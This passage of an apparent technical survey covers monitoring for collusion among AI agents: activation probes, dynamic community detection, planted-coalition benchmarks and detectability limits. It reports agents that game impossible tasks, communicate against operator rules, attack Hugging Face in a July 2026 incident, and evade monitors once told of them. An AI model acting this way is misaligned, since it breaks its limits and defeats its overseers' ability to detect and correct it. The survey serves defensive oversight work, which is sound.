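The language-model test used one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, rather than several agents. Berg and colleagues gave it short texts about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and treated its hidden states at the four names as if they were four agents. When the texts described two teams, the method found the right teams in all five runs, and when the texts reassigned people, it found the new teams. The differences were small, however, with a ratio of only about 1.09 for the original teams. The results show that a model represents the teams it reads about, but not whether real agents would form detectable groups.

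When the texts named one set of teams but described people working across them, the method grouped people by their named teams in every run. It identified the actual working groups only when the team names were missing. If the same happens with real agents, whose prompts often name their team, the method might return the official teams and miss a coalition with members from several of them. Berg and colleagues recommend the method as a screening tool and say that it can't detect collusion or intent by itself.

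### Probes that look for collusion

Rose and colleagues look more directly for signs of collusion. They train a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations of agents that are known to be colluding or honest. Training finds a direction, $d$, that separates the two. Each agent's score is then

$$s_j = z_j \cdot d$$

where $z_j$ is its list of activations, adjusted to a common scale. A higher score means that the agent's internal state looks more like a colluder's.

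The next step is to combine the agents' scores. Peak Suspicion uses the highest score in the group. Deception Split, designed for four agents of which two collude, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* adapts a statistic that works for a coalition $C$ of any size:

$$S(C) = \frac{\bar{s}_C - \bar{s}_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{1/|C| + 1/|\text{rest}|}}$$

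Here $\bar{s}$ is an average score, and the monitor chooses the coalition with the highest $S(C)$. The table compares a group with two suspicious agents and a group with one:

| Agents' scores | Peak Suspicion | Deception Split | Highest S(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 2.6, 0.2, −0.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8, for the first two agents |
| 3.0, 0.1, 0.1, −0.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.6, for the first agent |

Another measure, Activation Alignment, doesn't use the probe. It averages the similarity of the activations over all pairs of agents:

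$$S_{\text{align}} = \binom{n}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \cos(z_i, z_j)$$

Rose and colleagues trained their probes on simulated committees, in which colluders tried to steer a vote, and tested them on other tasks. In one, an agent counted cards at blackjack and signalled the count to a partner through ordinary table talk. The best measure for each of four models had an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. A Claude Sonnet model that read the conversations caught only 11 of 20 colluding games, even after seeing examples from the committees.

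Results were weaker on tasks such as sabotaging code reviews or manipulating a stock price. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best measure caught 38% of the colluding runs. If it did equally well on the 10,000 groups in the earlier example, it would find about two of the five colluding groups and raise 100 false alarms.

The probes were weaker still when nobody had told the agents to collude. In a set-up much like Cahyono's, pairs of agents approved work they could not check. Of five measures, three did no better than chance and the best had an AUC of 0.73. A language model that read the agents' written explanations found collusive reasoning in only 2 of 229 such rounds.

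Tracking could help, because an operator can collect evidence about the same group over many snapshots. Repeating an ordinary test would cause more false alarms, however. If each snapshot has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, an honest group has a 63% chance of at least one in 100 snapshots. Rose and colleagues propose a running total that avoids this problem. It starts at 1, and each snapshot's p-value, $p$, multiplies it by

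$$F(p) = \frac{1 - p + p \ln p}{p (\ln p)^2}$$

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by about 4.5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.64. If the operator raises an alarm when the total reaches 100, an honest group has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering one. Four snapshots in a row with a p-value of 0.01 would reach that limit. To expect no more than one false alarm among 10,000 honest groups, the operator would set the limit at 10,000, which seven such snapshots would reach. Each p-value must be valid whatever happened in earlier snapshots, so overlapping windows would break the guarantee. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested the procedure at scale.

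### Honest groups that resemble colluders

High scores for a probe can be misleading if the honest groups in the test are too easy to recognize. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* therefore includes several kinds of honest agents that resemble colluders in some way. Its main comparison uses 2,900 simulated committee discussions:

| Type of discussion | Number | What some of the agents received |
|---|---|---|
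| Collusion | 1,000 | A secret instruction to steer the vote and, if there were at least two colluders, a private channel |
| Honest coordination | 600 | An instruction with an honest motive, and a similar channel |
| Refusal | 300 | The collusion instruction, plus a note that the agent has declined |
| Open preference | 150 | A preference for the same option, which they may state openly |
| Cost pressure | 150 | Nothing private, but a public message favours the option because of its cost |
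| Ordinary discussion | 700 | Nothing extra |

The first pitfall is scoring a discussion after the vote. A rule that flags any discussion with a vote for the colluders' option had an AUC of 0.990 for successful collusion, but it can't be used before the vote. Language models that read the discussions had an AUC of 0.97 after the vote but only 0.67 before it, and an operator who wants a warning needs the figure from before the vote.

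A probe can also detect the instruction to collude instead of the decision to do it. The table compares three ways of training one.

| Training examples | AUC, colluders against refusers | The same, with the instruction removed | Attempts caught before the vote at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders and honest agents, as in Rose and colleagues' method | 0.46 | — | 6% |
| Colluders and all the honest types | 1.00 | 0.61 | 86% |
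| Agents free to choose: those who joined and those who refused | 0.93 | 0.73 | 19% |

The second probe performed very well only when the text that the model processed included the instruction. It also flagged 59% of the discussions in which agents received the instruction but never acted on it. Such a probe could still be useful if an attacker had hidden an instruction in an agent's input. An operator who can read the prompts could look for the instruction there instead.

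The same problem could affect a tracker that uses only contact data. A simple classifier used the length and number of an agent's messages, the agent's place in the speaking order and the size of the committee. It separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUC of 0.883, but colluders from refusers with an AUC of only 0.542. Comparing colluders only with ordinary agents would have made these surface features look like good evidence of collusion.

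The third pitfall is to assume that text monitors are bad at detecting collusion in the text they read because a probe outperforms them. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote, and most of those attempts failed. A classifier given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of all attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. An operator who also logged the private channels would have had more text to examine.

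False-alarm rates can also change between tasks. A threshold that gave 1% false alarms on one task gave 2.5% or 4% on another. The operator can reset the threshold using honest activity from the new task, without examples of collusion. Agents that know about the monitor are harder to catch. Telling all the agents about it reduced the share of collusion attempts caught from 87% to 71%, and telling the colluders to evade it reduced the share to 55%.

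Probes can detect collusion even without instructions to collude. In another test, the researchers trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights and left it out of every prompt. The second probe separated these agents from honestly trained ones with an AUC of 0.995. At its original threshold, however, it flagged every colluding group and 21% of the groups with honestly trained agents. The third probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups.

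The third probe comes closest to detecting a decision to collude. Adding more honest examples to its training raised its catch rate on the committees from 19% to 45%. Its worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated honestly in private, because it responded more to private agreement than to a hidden aim.

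## Measuring the detector on planted coalitions

An operator rarely knows which groups in a real log are colluding, so they can't use it to count how many a monitor missed. Testers therefore plant colluding groups in artificial data. *Colosseum* and the experiments of Berg and colleagues planted them using prompts and rewards, but testing the tracker itself requires only an artificial network.

### How to plant a group

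The simplest method is a planted partition. The tester assigns every agent to a group, then links each pair with a higher probability if both are in the same group. Suppose 1,000 agents belong to 20 groups of 50, and the probabilities are 0.2 within a group and 0.005 between groups. Each agent then has on average 9.8 links inside its group and 4.75 outside.

To test tracking, the tester also scripts events. Five agents from different teams might start contacting each other on day 10, and two honest teams might merge on day 14 as the probability of a tie between them rises from 0.005 to 0.2.

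Programs that generate such networks differ in how they let groups change over time. *Benchmark model to assess community structure in evolving networks* (Granell, Darst and colleagues, 2015) made groups grow and shrink, or merge and split, in a repeating cycle. *Sketch-based community detection in evolving networks* (2020) added a cycle in which groups die out and new agents form other groups. Greene and colleagues' generator changes a fixed share of the groups at every step. In the settings listed in *Revealing Dynamic Communities in networks using genetic algorithm* (2017), 10% of groups disappear, 10% split and 10% grow or shrink by a quarter.

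Other generators give the tester more control. *Evaluating Community Detection Algorithms for Progressively Evolving Graphs* (Cazabet, Boudebza and Rossetti, 2020) provides a small language for writing any history, including groups that vanish and return, whereas RDyn, an earlier generator, picks events at random. *DynBenchmark* (Brisson, Bothorel and Duminy, 2025) lets the tester set the distribution of group sizes, lifetimes and turnover. The generator in *Mosaic benchmark networks* (Asgari, Cazabet and Borgnat, 2023) produces individual contacts with timestamps, so its output is the closest to a message log.

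| Generator | Main assumption | Problem when testing a monitor of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Granell and colleagues | The number of agents never changes | Real agents start and stop all the time |
| Greene and colleagues | Events happen at every step | There are no quiet periods in which to count false alarms |
| RDyn | A group counts only while it is well separated from the rest | Faint coalitions are missing from the answer key |
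| Cazabet and colleagues | Small groups are dense, and most ties persist | Coalitions that communicate along a chain are missing |
| Brisson and colleagues | Each snapshot's ties are a new random draw | Colluders don't keep the same contacts |
| Asgari and colleagues | Each tie produces contacts at random times, at a steady average rate | Scheduled agents act in bursts |

The assumption about density matters most for small coalitions. Cazabet and colleagues set the share of possible ties in a group of $n$ members to

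$$p_{\text{in}} = (n-1)^{\alpha-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, a group of five has 76% of its possible ties and a group of 100 has 40%. Smaller groups were also denser in the large networks they examined. But a detector could do well on every group this generator plants and still miss five colluders who pass messages down a line. In 2019, Cazabet and Rossetti listed the realism of planted communities as an open question.

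### Scoring the groups in each snapshot

The usual score for a detector is normalized mutual information (NMI), which measures how much the detected division reveals about the planted one. If $X$ is the planted division and $Y$ the detected one, a common version is

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(X;Y)}{H(X) + H(Y)}$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. The score is 1 if the divisions are identical and 0 if they are independent. Even random divisions usually share some information, especially if they have many small groups. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for this by subtracting the amount expected by chance, $E[I]$:

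$$\mathrm{AMI} = \frac{I(X;Y) - E[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(X)+H(Y)\right) - E[I]}$$

The choice of score can determine which detector ranks first. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) reports tests of popular algorithms in which biases in the traditional measure significantly affected which one looked best.

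A more basic problem is that both scores cover the whole population. Suppose one agent from each of five teams joins a coalition, and the answer key puts those five agents in their own group. One detector returns the 20 assigned teams and misses the coalition. Another finds the coalition exactly but merges two honest teams.

| Detector | NMI | Best overlap of any detected group with the coalition |
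|---|---|---|
| Returns the 20 assigned teams | 0.995 | 0.02 |
| Finds the coalition but merges two honest teams | 0.988 | 1 |

An operator who chose by NMI would pick the detector that missed the coalition. The same is true of AMI, where that detector still scores about 0.994 and ranks higher. The coalition is only 0.5% of the agents, so misplacing all of it barely lowers the score. Cambe and colleagues point out that mutual information also doesn't show where two divisions differ. A tester should therefore report the overlap with the planted coalition separately.

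### Scoring identity over time

Averaging NMI over snapshots doesn't measure whether the detector recognizes a group from one snapshot to the next. Cazabet and colleagues solve this by treating each agent in each snapshot as a separate item and computing a single NMI over all the items. Suppose two equally large groups last for six snapshots, and the detector finds the right members every time but gives one group a new label after the third snapshot. The average NMI over snapshots is 1, but the NMI over all the items is 0.8.

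Granell and colleagues instead compare short sequences. With a window of two snapshots, an agent counts as correctly placed only if its move, or its decision to stay, matches the planted history.

Cazabet and colleagues tested six methods on networks with about 100 nodes and 1,200 snapshots, and named three kinds of error:

- Glitches, in which single nodes briefly jump to another group
- Identity loss, in which a group gets a new label after a short disturbance
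- Oversimplification, in which the method merges distinct groups to make the history smoother

Clustering each snapshot separately gave some of the best scores within snapshots but some of the least stable histories. It also scored best over time when the groups were sharply separated, but a method that smoothed the network using the previous groups usually did better when the groups were blurred. Stability alone is a poor goal, because a detector that never changed its groups would be perfectly stable.

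A detector can also score well on membership but report events wrongly. Brisson and colleagues ran Louvain on networks in which a group might keep only a quarter of its members from one snapshot to the next. Louvain's NMI for the agents' moves was still about 0.9. But in a set of networks where groups kept half their members, it reported too many births early on and too many partial mergers throughout. An operator who treated every birth as a possible coalition would have investigated groups that were not new. All the planted groups in these tests had at least ten members.

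### Scoring alarms

A monitor's users care more about how soon it warns them and how often it is wrong than about how it partitions the agents. Detection delay is the time from the coalition's first joint action to the first correct alarm. It should be measured to the moment the detector could have raised that alarm, so it includes the wait for the snapshot to end and for any further snapshots that smoothing requires.

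The tester has to define what counts as a correct alarm before running the test. For a coalition of five agents, the rule might be that the flagged group includes at least three of the five and that coalition members make up at least half of the group. Without the second condition, an alarm that flagged all 1,000 agents would count as correct.

False alarms per week are easier to interpret than a percentage. A monitor that checks 50 honest groups in each hourly snapshot makes 8,400 checks a week, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means 84 alarms to investigate.

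Delay can be misleading if the tester averages only the coalitions that the detector caught. Suppose there are ten coalitions in four weeks of data:

| Detector | Caught | Median delay of those caught | False alarms per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 6 hours | 10 |
| B | 4 of 10 | 1 hour | 1 |

Detector B looks faster, perhaps because it caught only the obvious cases. If missed coalitions count as having an infinite delay, B's median delay is infinite. B may still be the better choice for an operator with few investigators, because it raises few false alarms.

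### When no algorithm can find the groups

Some planted groups are impossible to find, so a detector that misses them isn't at fault. The best-known limit is for a large, sparse network with two equal groups. If each pair in the same group is linked with probability $c_{\text{in}}/n$ and each pair in different groups with probability $c_{\text{out}}/n$, where $n$ is the number of agents, an agent has on average $c = (c_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}})/2$ ties. An algorithm can do better than chance only if

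$$c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}} > 2\sqrt{c}$$

With an average of nine ties per agent, the gap between $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ must be greater than 6 for the groups to be recoverable from the graph. At the limit, $c_{\text{in}}$ is 12 and $c_{\text{out}}$ is 6, so an agent has on average six ties to its own group and three to the other. If those averages were 5.5 and 3.5, the groups would exist but nobody could recover them. The difference between an agent's number of ties to each group varies by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{c}$, or 3 here, and the average difference has to be larger than that.

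Colluding groups below the limit can still cause harm, because colluders may already know their partners from a shared prompt or a private channel and so don't need to find each other in the graph. This is an exception to the argument in *Message passing methods on complex networks* (2022) that groups below the limit don't matter because, if no algorithm can detect them, no real-world process can depend on them either.

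Following the groups over time lowers the limit. Ghasemian, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Detectability thresholds and optimal algorithms for community structure in dynamic networks*, assume that each agent keeps its group from one snapshot to the next with probability $\eta$ and otherwise gets a random one. For two groups, their condition is equivalent to

$$c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}} > 2\sqrt{c}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\eta^2}{1+\eta^2}}$$

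The table gives the limit for an average of nine ties:

| Probability of keeping the group | Gap must be greater than | Ties to own group, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.65 | 5.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.81 | 5.2 |
| 0.95 | 1.36 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.5 |

If no agent ever changes groups, any difference is sufficient, given enough snapshots. The formula assumes an unlimited record, and Ghasemian and colleagues' algorithms use later snapshots as well as earlier ones. A live monitor has a limited record and no later snapshots, so it will do worse. Mathematicians have proved the limit for two groups in a single network, but the version for changing networks is a conjecture supported by simulations.

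Ghasemian and colleagues also assume that the ties in each snapshot are independent of those in the last. Real ties often persist, and how long they last can help reveal groups. In *Random graph models for dynamic networks* (2016), an algorithm found groups well below the usual limit because ties inside groups lasted longer than ties between them, but it needed many snapshots.

### Why small coalitions are harder

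These limits assume that each group is a fixed share of the network, so evidence about a group comes from hundreds or thousands of agents. A coalition of five has at most ten internal ties, however large the network is. Each member has at most four of these ties and may have more ties to honest agents than to the coalition.

Taylor, Caceres and Mucha (2016), in *Super-resolution community detection for layer-aggregated multilayer networks*, calculated the smallest group that a standard method can find. The method looks for groups in the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that compares actual ties with those expected by chance. If the analyst adds up $L$ snapshots of $N$ agents and the group is active in $T$ of them, the group must have more than

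$$K^* = \frac{\sqrt{NL}}{T}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\rho - p}$$

members, where $\rho$ is the density of ties inside the group and $p$ is the density elsewhere.

In one snapshot of 1,000 agents with a background density of 1%, the detection limit for a fully connected group is 3.2 agents, so five colluders are detectable. If they have only half their possible ties, the limit rises to 6.4 and the method misses them. It also misses a fully connected group of five if the background density is 5%, because the limit is then 7.3.

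Detection is harder still in real networks, because the formula assumes the rest of the network has no structure. A group's signal is proportional to $K(\rho - p)$, where $K$ is its size. Five fully connected colluders have a signal of about 5, while an honest team of 50 with a fifth of its possible ties has a signal of 9.5. In a network with 20 such teams, the coalition would rank below all of them.

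Adding snapshots together can make a group easier or harder to detect. Taylor and colleagues planted four fully connected groups of eight among 10,000 agents, with a background density of about 1%. The detection limit in a single snapshot is 10.1 members, so none of the four could be detected. The table shows the limit from the formula when the analyst adds exactly the snapshots in which the group was active, and when they add all 32.

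| Snapshots in which the group was active | Limit, adding only those snapshots | Limit, adding all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8 | 19.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 11.4 |
| 7 | 3.8 | 8.1 |
| 9 | 3.4 | 6.3 |

Only the longest-lasting group would be detectable in the full total. As with the influence campaigns, no single window is best for every group. Groups just above the limit are also hard to identify accurately.

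Keeping only repeated ties can lower the limit much further. Two unrelated agents have a one-in-a-million chance of being in contact in each of three given snapshots, so about 50 unrelated pairs would remain among 10,000 agents. The eight colluders would keep all 28 of their ties. However, honest teammates also contact each other repeatedly, and the rule would remove colluders who missed one snapshot.

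The formula gives a limit for this method only. In a sparse network, a program can list every fully connected set of five agents, and such sets rarely arise by chance. Larger and looser groups take much longer to search for. *Computational Lower Bounds for Community Detection on Random Graphs* (Hajek, Wu and Xu, 2014) showed that when the network is not too sparse, a slow search can sometimes detect far smaller groups than any fast algorithm can. This result assumes that a problem called planted clique has no fast solution. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) found a similar gap for planted groups with any pattern of ties. Some coalitions may therefore leave enough evidence in the log to be detected in principle, while a monitor has no practical way to find them.

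### A planted split in a financial network

A detector with a good overall score can still detect a change late, as a simulation of companies shows. *LLM-Enhanced Dynamic Financial Knowledge Graphs for Cross-Entity Signal Propagation and Alpha Discovery* (Zhang, 2026) simulated 300 firms in six communities over 750 trading days. The largest community split in two on day 375. The detector ran Louvain every 21 trading days on a copy of the network that lacked 20% of the real ties and contained some false ones.

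Across 20 runs, the average NMI between the detected and planted communities was 0.86. Firms changed community on day 375, but the detector detected the new group only gradually, as the average number of communities it found rose from about six towards seven over the following months. Each old tie had an 85% chance of surviving each update, so half of the ties between the two new communities were still there after about four months.

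Zhang regards this lag as correct behaviour, because real industries also separate slowly. An operator watching agents would still get the warning late. The operator can shorten the delay by letting old ties expire sooner, so that the graph reflects recent messages and changes faster. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because the group that split was the largest of the six. Before the split, the detector sometimes merged the two smallest communities.

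### Predicting alliances from negotiations

Human players of the board game Diplomacy provide a test in which nobody scripted the coalitions. Seven players negotiate privately in pairs, then move simultaneously, and they can break their promises. In *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to predict these shifting alliances from the text of 140 online games.

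The method first looks for agreements. GPT-4o, a general language model, lists the places two players discussed. A model trained on Diplomacy then predicts each unit's move before and after the conversation, and a classifier uses the change to decide whether the players agreed on a move. In five games the researchers labelled by hand, 2.6% of 16,962 cases contained an agreement.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
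|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Predicted moves alone | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Precision is the share of reported agreements that were real, recall is the share of real agreements that the method found, and F1 combines the two. The best method missed about half the real agreements, and more than a third of its reports were wrong.

The next stage predicts which agreements the players will keep. It scores each agreement by its value to both players and by how likely each thinks the other is to keep it, then ranks it against alternative moves. Of the agreements that players kept, it ranked 94% first in the hand-labelled games and 74% first in the automatically labelled ones (mean reciprocal rank, counting only first places). A ranking based only on the estimated value of the moves put 28% and 36% first.

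The second stage is much more accurate than the first, but it can rank only agreements that someone has already found. An operator would have to run both, so the first stage's recall of 0.48 limits the whole system. The method also had access to all private messages, and the researchers assumed there were no side channels. Applying it to AI agents would require a model that predicts their actions, and few workplaces have rules as clear as a board game's.

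### A test protocol

An operator can avoid many of the generators' unrealistic assumptions by planting coalitions in real logs. The tester chooses some agents, adds artificial messages or shared actions between them, and leaves everything else as it was. The log then keeps its real schedules, hubs and honest teams. The tester should vary at least four properties:

| Property | Example values |
|---|---|
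| Size | 5, 10 or 30 agents |
| Density | A single line, 70% of possible ties, or all of them |
| Lifetime | 10 minutes, 4 hours or 3 days |
| Members replaced per snapshot | None, 20% or 40% |

These values give 81 combinations. Planting 20 coalitions for each takes 1,620 trials, and the results for a single combination are still rough. If the detector catches 18 of 20, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. The tester should report the combinations separately, because the average could be good even if the detector missed every small, short-lived coalition.

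Each planted coalition should have an honest twin, a group with the same size, density, lifetime and turnover but a legitimate task. Planting a coalition adds activity, so a detector might flag the colluders because they became busier. If it flags the honest twins as often as the colluders, it is detecting close contact rather than collusion. Some twins should draw members from several assigned teams, as temporary working groups do. Otherwise the detector could succeed just by checking whether a group is on the team list.

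To count false alarms, the tester should run the detector on several weeks of logs with nothing planted. Those weeks could contain real collusion, so someone should read a sample of the flagged messages before counting the alarms as false.

The tester should choose the window length, matching threshold and alarm level using only logs from before the test period. With 12 weeks of logs, this could mean tuning on the first eight and testing on the last four. Splitting the days at random would put the same long-lived teams in both sets and make the detector look better than it is. The detector should process the test snapshots in order, without access to later ones. If the operator changes a setting after seeing the results, the last four weeks become tuning data and the next test needs new logs.

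## Comparing planted coalitions with recorded coordination

A detector that finds planted coalitions may still miss real ones if the two differ in size, density or speed of growth. Few records of real coordination are detailed enough to check this. The most detailed one for AI agents comes from the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. The closest precedent among accounts run by people is a study of Twitter before two elections.

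### How the Hugging Face group formed

Starting July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. But an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible as written, and agents with such tasks began looking for other ways to get a passing score. While searching, some noticed traces of other agents in the package repository they all used.

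At about 23:00 UTC on July 8, one agent posted a request for help in the repository. Wijk and colleagues, from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, counted 53 agents and 1,188 messages there after three hours, and 76 agents and 1,953 messages after six. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

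Other agents had set up a board elsewhere in the repository about five hours before the founder set up its own, without the founder knowing. Agents had also exchanged messages through the repository in June, but OpenAI erased those messages when it replaced the repository on July 6. New agents were communicating by 17:00 on July 8, less than a day after the first of them started running.

The board later grew partly because OpenAI launched more batches of agents on July 10 and 11, and many of those agents found it.

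### Who worked with whom

Different agents directed the work at different times:

| Period (UTC) | Main activity | Who directed it |
|---|---|---|
| July 8, 23:00 to July 9, 09:00 | Asking for help and sharing answers | No main coordinator reported |
| July 9, 09:00 to July 11, 05:00 | Shared projects to get passing scores on impossible tasks | The founder's successor, among others |
| July 11, 05:00 to July 12, 01:30 | The attack on Hugging Face | Several coordinators, who gave agents separate parts of the work |
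| July 12, 01:30 to the end of July 13 | Much less activity | A different coordinator by July 13 |

The newer agent, the founder's successor, arrived about ten hours after the board began and asked the founder for its notes. The founder sent them and decided the successor could take over the research, but kept running for a while. The same morning, the founder asked the board for help getting access to Hugging Face. Another agent took up the request about a day later, probably through an intermediary.

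The successor's share of all assignments was about 20% on July 9 and about 5% by July 11, which gives the average of roughly 10% reported earlier. These shares are uncertain because Wijk and colleagues had to compare counts from two different ways of identifying an assignment.

Much of this work passed through several agents. For one project, the successor put a long-running agent in charge, and that agent recruited others that had nearly used up their budgets. The recruits ran experiments that could end their own runs. At least a dozen agents sent suggestions and files to one recruit, which stopped soon afterwards. On a graph of messages, this recruit would briefly have looked like a coordinator, although it was carrying out someone else's plan.

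Agents also worked in smaller teams with others that had exactly the same task. Three agents used names that began with the same task number and left messages in each other's mailboxes. An agent could therefore belong to both a task team and a large project.

Agents changed projects quickly. On the morning of July 11, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Of the 533 agents already established on the board, more than 90% (at least 480) joined, so at most about 220 of the 700 attackers were more recent arrivals.

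Around 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running simultaneously. By early that morning, all 11 agents that an AI classifier had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended these runs, because the agents had not discussed many budgets running out together. A different agent was coordinating others on July 13, so losing the earlier coordinators did not end the group.

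The account has some weak points. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. They also had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. In tests, half of the reconstructed times were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off.

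### What hourly and daily snapshots would have shown

No published study has run a tracker on this board, so the analysis below is inferred from the reported times rather than measured. It assumes that the monitor had access to the board, drew an edge whenever one agent addressed another, and ended snapshots on the hour or at midnight UTC.

| Event | Visible with hourly snapshots | Visible with daily snapshots |
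|---|---|---|
| First exchanges, after 23:00 on July 8 | By about midnight | By about midnight |
| Successor takes over, about 09:00 on July 9 | 10:00 on July 9 | Midnight at the end of July 9 |
| Agents start switching to the attack, about 06:00 on July 11 | 07:00 on July 11 | Midnight at the end of July 11 |
| Many agents stop, about 01:30 on July 12 | 03:00 on July 12 | Midnight at the end of July 13 |

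The daily snapshots would have caught the first exchanges early only by luck. If the founder had posted two hours later, the first daily snapshot to include the board would have ended 23 hours after the post. A rule requiring a group to appear three days in a row would have given a warning at the end of July 10, a few hours before the attack escalated. The later post would have delayed that warning to the end of July 11, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems.

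The mass exit would have taken longest to appear. The daily snapshot for July 12 would include every agent that sent a message in the first 90 minutes of the day, so most of the group would still seem present. Only the July 13 snapshot would show that they had gone.

Daily snapshots would also have made the projects harder to tell apart. *Temporal Nuances of Coordination Network Semantics* explains that if A works with B in one window and B works with C much later, a combined graph can put A and C in the same community even though they are unrelated. On July 11, hundreds of agents left one project for another within hours, and each could have linked its old partners to its new ones in that day's graph.

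Hourly snapshots can also miss slow exchanges. The response to the founder's request for access to Hugging Face came about 26 hours later, so no hourly graph would connect the two. An operator would need a longer window or a record of which message each agent was answering.

Rapid growth could also make the matching rule fail. If a group keeps all its members and grows by a factor of $g$ between snapshots, the two versions have an overlap of $1/g$. The 53 agents from the first three hours and the 76 from the first six have an overlap of at least 53/76, or 0.70, which passes a threshold of 0.5. But the daily snapshot for July 8 would cover only the board's first hour, and the group had probably more than doubled by the end of July 9. A daily tracker with that threshold would then record a new group on July 9 instead of a growing one.

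After the mass exit, the overlap would depend on how many agents remained. If fewer than half did, the tracker would record the remaining agents as a new group. Some time after July 13, another set of agents found the board and began using the signature scheme the earlier agents had invented. A tracker that matched groups by membership would probably count these agents as a separate group, but one that matched groups by channel would treat them as a continuation of the earlier group.

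Edge weights would also depend on whether the monitor counted messages or entries. Agents split each file into many small entries, so the 5,855 files that Wijk and colleagues identified took up 1,048,169 entries, an average of 179 each. If the monitor counted entries, sending one average file would create as strong a tie as sending 179 messages.

### When any contact is an alarm

A first warning did not require any of this tracking. OpenAI had not permitted the agents to communicate, so a single message between them was already a violation. The earlier arithmetic about false alarms doesn't apply to such a deployment, because it has no honest teams for the detector to flag by mistake. An alarm can be wrong only if the monitor records contact that did not happen.

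That could easily happen with a shared repository, where two agents that install the same package have touched the same object without communicating. An edge should therefore mean that one agent read text another had written. A monitor that recorded such edges could have raised an alarm when the first agent read the founder's message, before a group existed.

Clustering would show the operator how many of the tens of thousands of agents are involved, although a simple search that follows every edge outward from the first message can do this too. Clustering would also help divide the resulting 1,200 agents into projects and teams, and help the operator choose which transcripts to read first. This incident had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits to analyse them.

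Contacts between agents might not have been enough to separate the projects well. To sort the messages by project, Wijk and colleagues gave a language model the context in which agents wrote and read them. The model still distinguished two kinds of work so poorly that the researchers merged those categories. During the sorting, they also matched important messages with the agents that read and acted on them. A graph of those links would show more directly which agents influenced which others than a graph of addressed messages would, but they have not published one.

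### Coordinated groups before two elections

Most deployments do permit contact, and the monitor then has to follow groups among a great deal of legitimate activity. Tardelli, Nizzoli and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Dynamics of Coordinated Online Behavior*, did this with Twitter accounts and describe their work as the first dynamic analysis of coordinated online behaviour. They used the British election data mentioned earlier and a larger set from the United States:

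| | British election, 2019 | US election, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | November 12 to December 12 | October 4 to November 3 |
| Tweets | 11.3 million | 263.5 million |
| Users | 1.18 million | 15.3 million |
| Average users per snapshot | 11,000 | 21,000 |
| Average edges per snapshot | 164,000 | 303,000 |

The snapshots contain few of the users because Tardelli and colleagues kept only the 1% who retweeted most. Their method then followed these steps:

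1. Divide the month into seven-day windows, each starting one day after the last.
2. In each window, link users who retweeted the same posts, with less weight for popular posts.
3. Keep only the statistically significant edges.
4. Link each user's copies in successive windows and cluster all the windows together with Leiden, an improved version of Louvain.

This is a cross-time method, so it is not suited to live monitoring.

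About 600 communities appeared in at least one British window and about 2,000 in at least one American window. Only a few lasted the whole month, but they contained the vast majority of the users. Tardelli and colleagues studied the ten largest communities in each country, most of which consisted of supporters of a party or cause. They did not try to determine which communities were harmful.

Some of these groups were steady and others changed a lot. One group of Labour supporters nearly doubled in size between November 21 and 26. A group of Hong Kong protesters who supported Donald Trump lost more than half its members in about two weeks. A group could also stay about the same size despite high turnover if similar numbers of people joined and left. In two groups, many people repeatedly left and came back. A tracker with a short memory might record them as departures and new recruits.

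The proportion of loyal members varied widely:

| Type of member | British groups | US groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in one group throughout | About 42% in the most polarized groups, 68% to 79% in three moderate ones | About 18% in most groups, 39% and 62% in two Republican ones |
| Moved at least three times and spent less than a third of the month in any group | Under 5% in six groups, up to 18% in the others | About 40% in most groups |

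Tardelli and colleagues attribute the difference between the countries to politics. Eight of the ten American groups were on the right, so people could move between them without changing their politics much. Most moves in both countries were between groups with similar views. The projects on the Hugging Face board also shared one aim, which may help explain why agents switched between them so readily.

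A single graph of the whole month produced mostly the same groups as tracking them over time, but it was a poor guide to their membership. In Britain, five of the seven groups from the single graph had more than 60% of their members in one of the dynamic groups, and in the US nine of ten did. But only three closely matched their dynamic counterparts in both size and membership over time. For most of the others, the overlap with the members at a given time was below 0.4. An operator who used one graph for a whole month could identify the right group and still investigate many wrong accounts.

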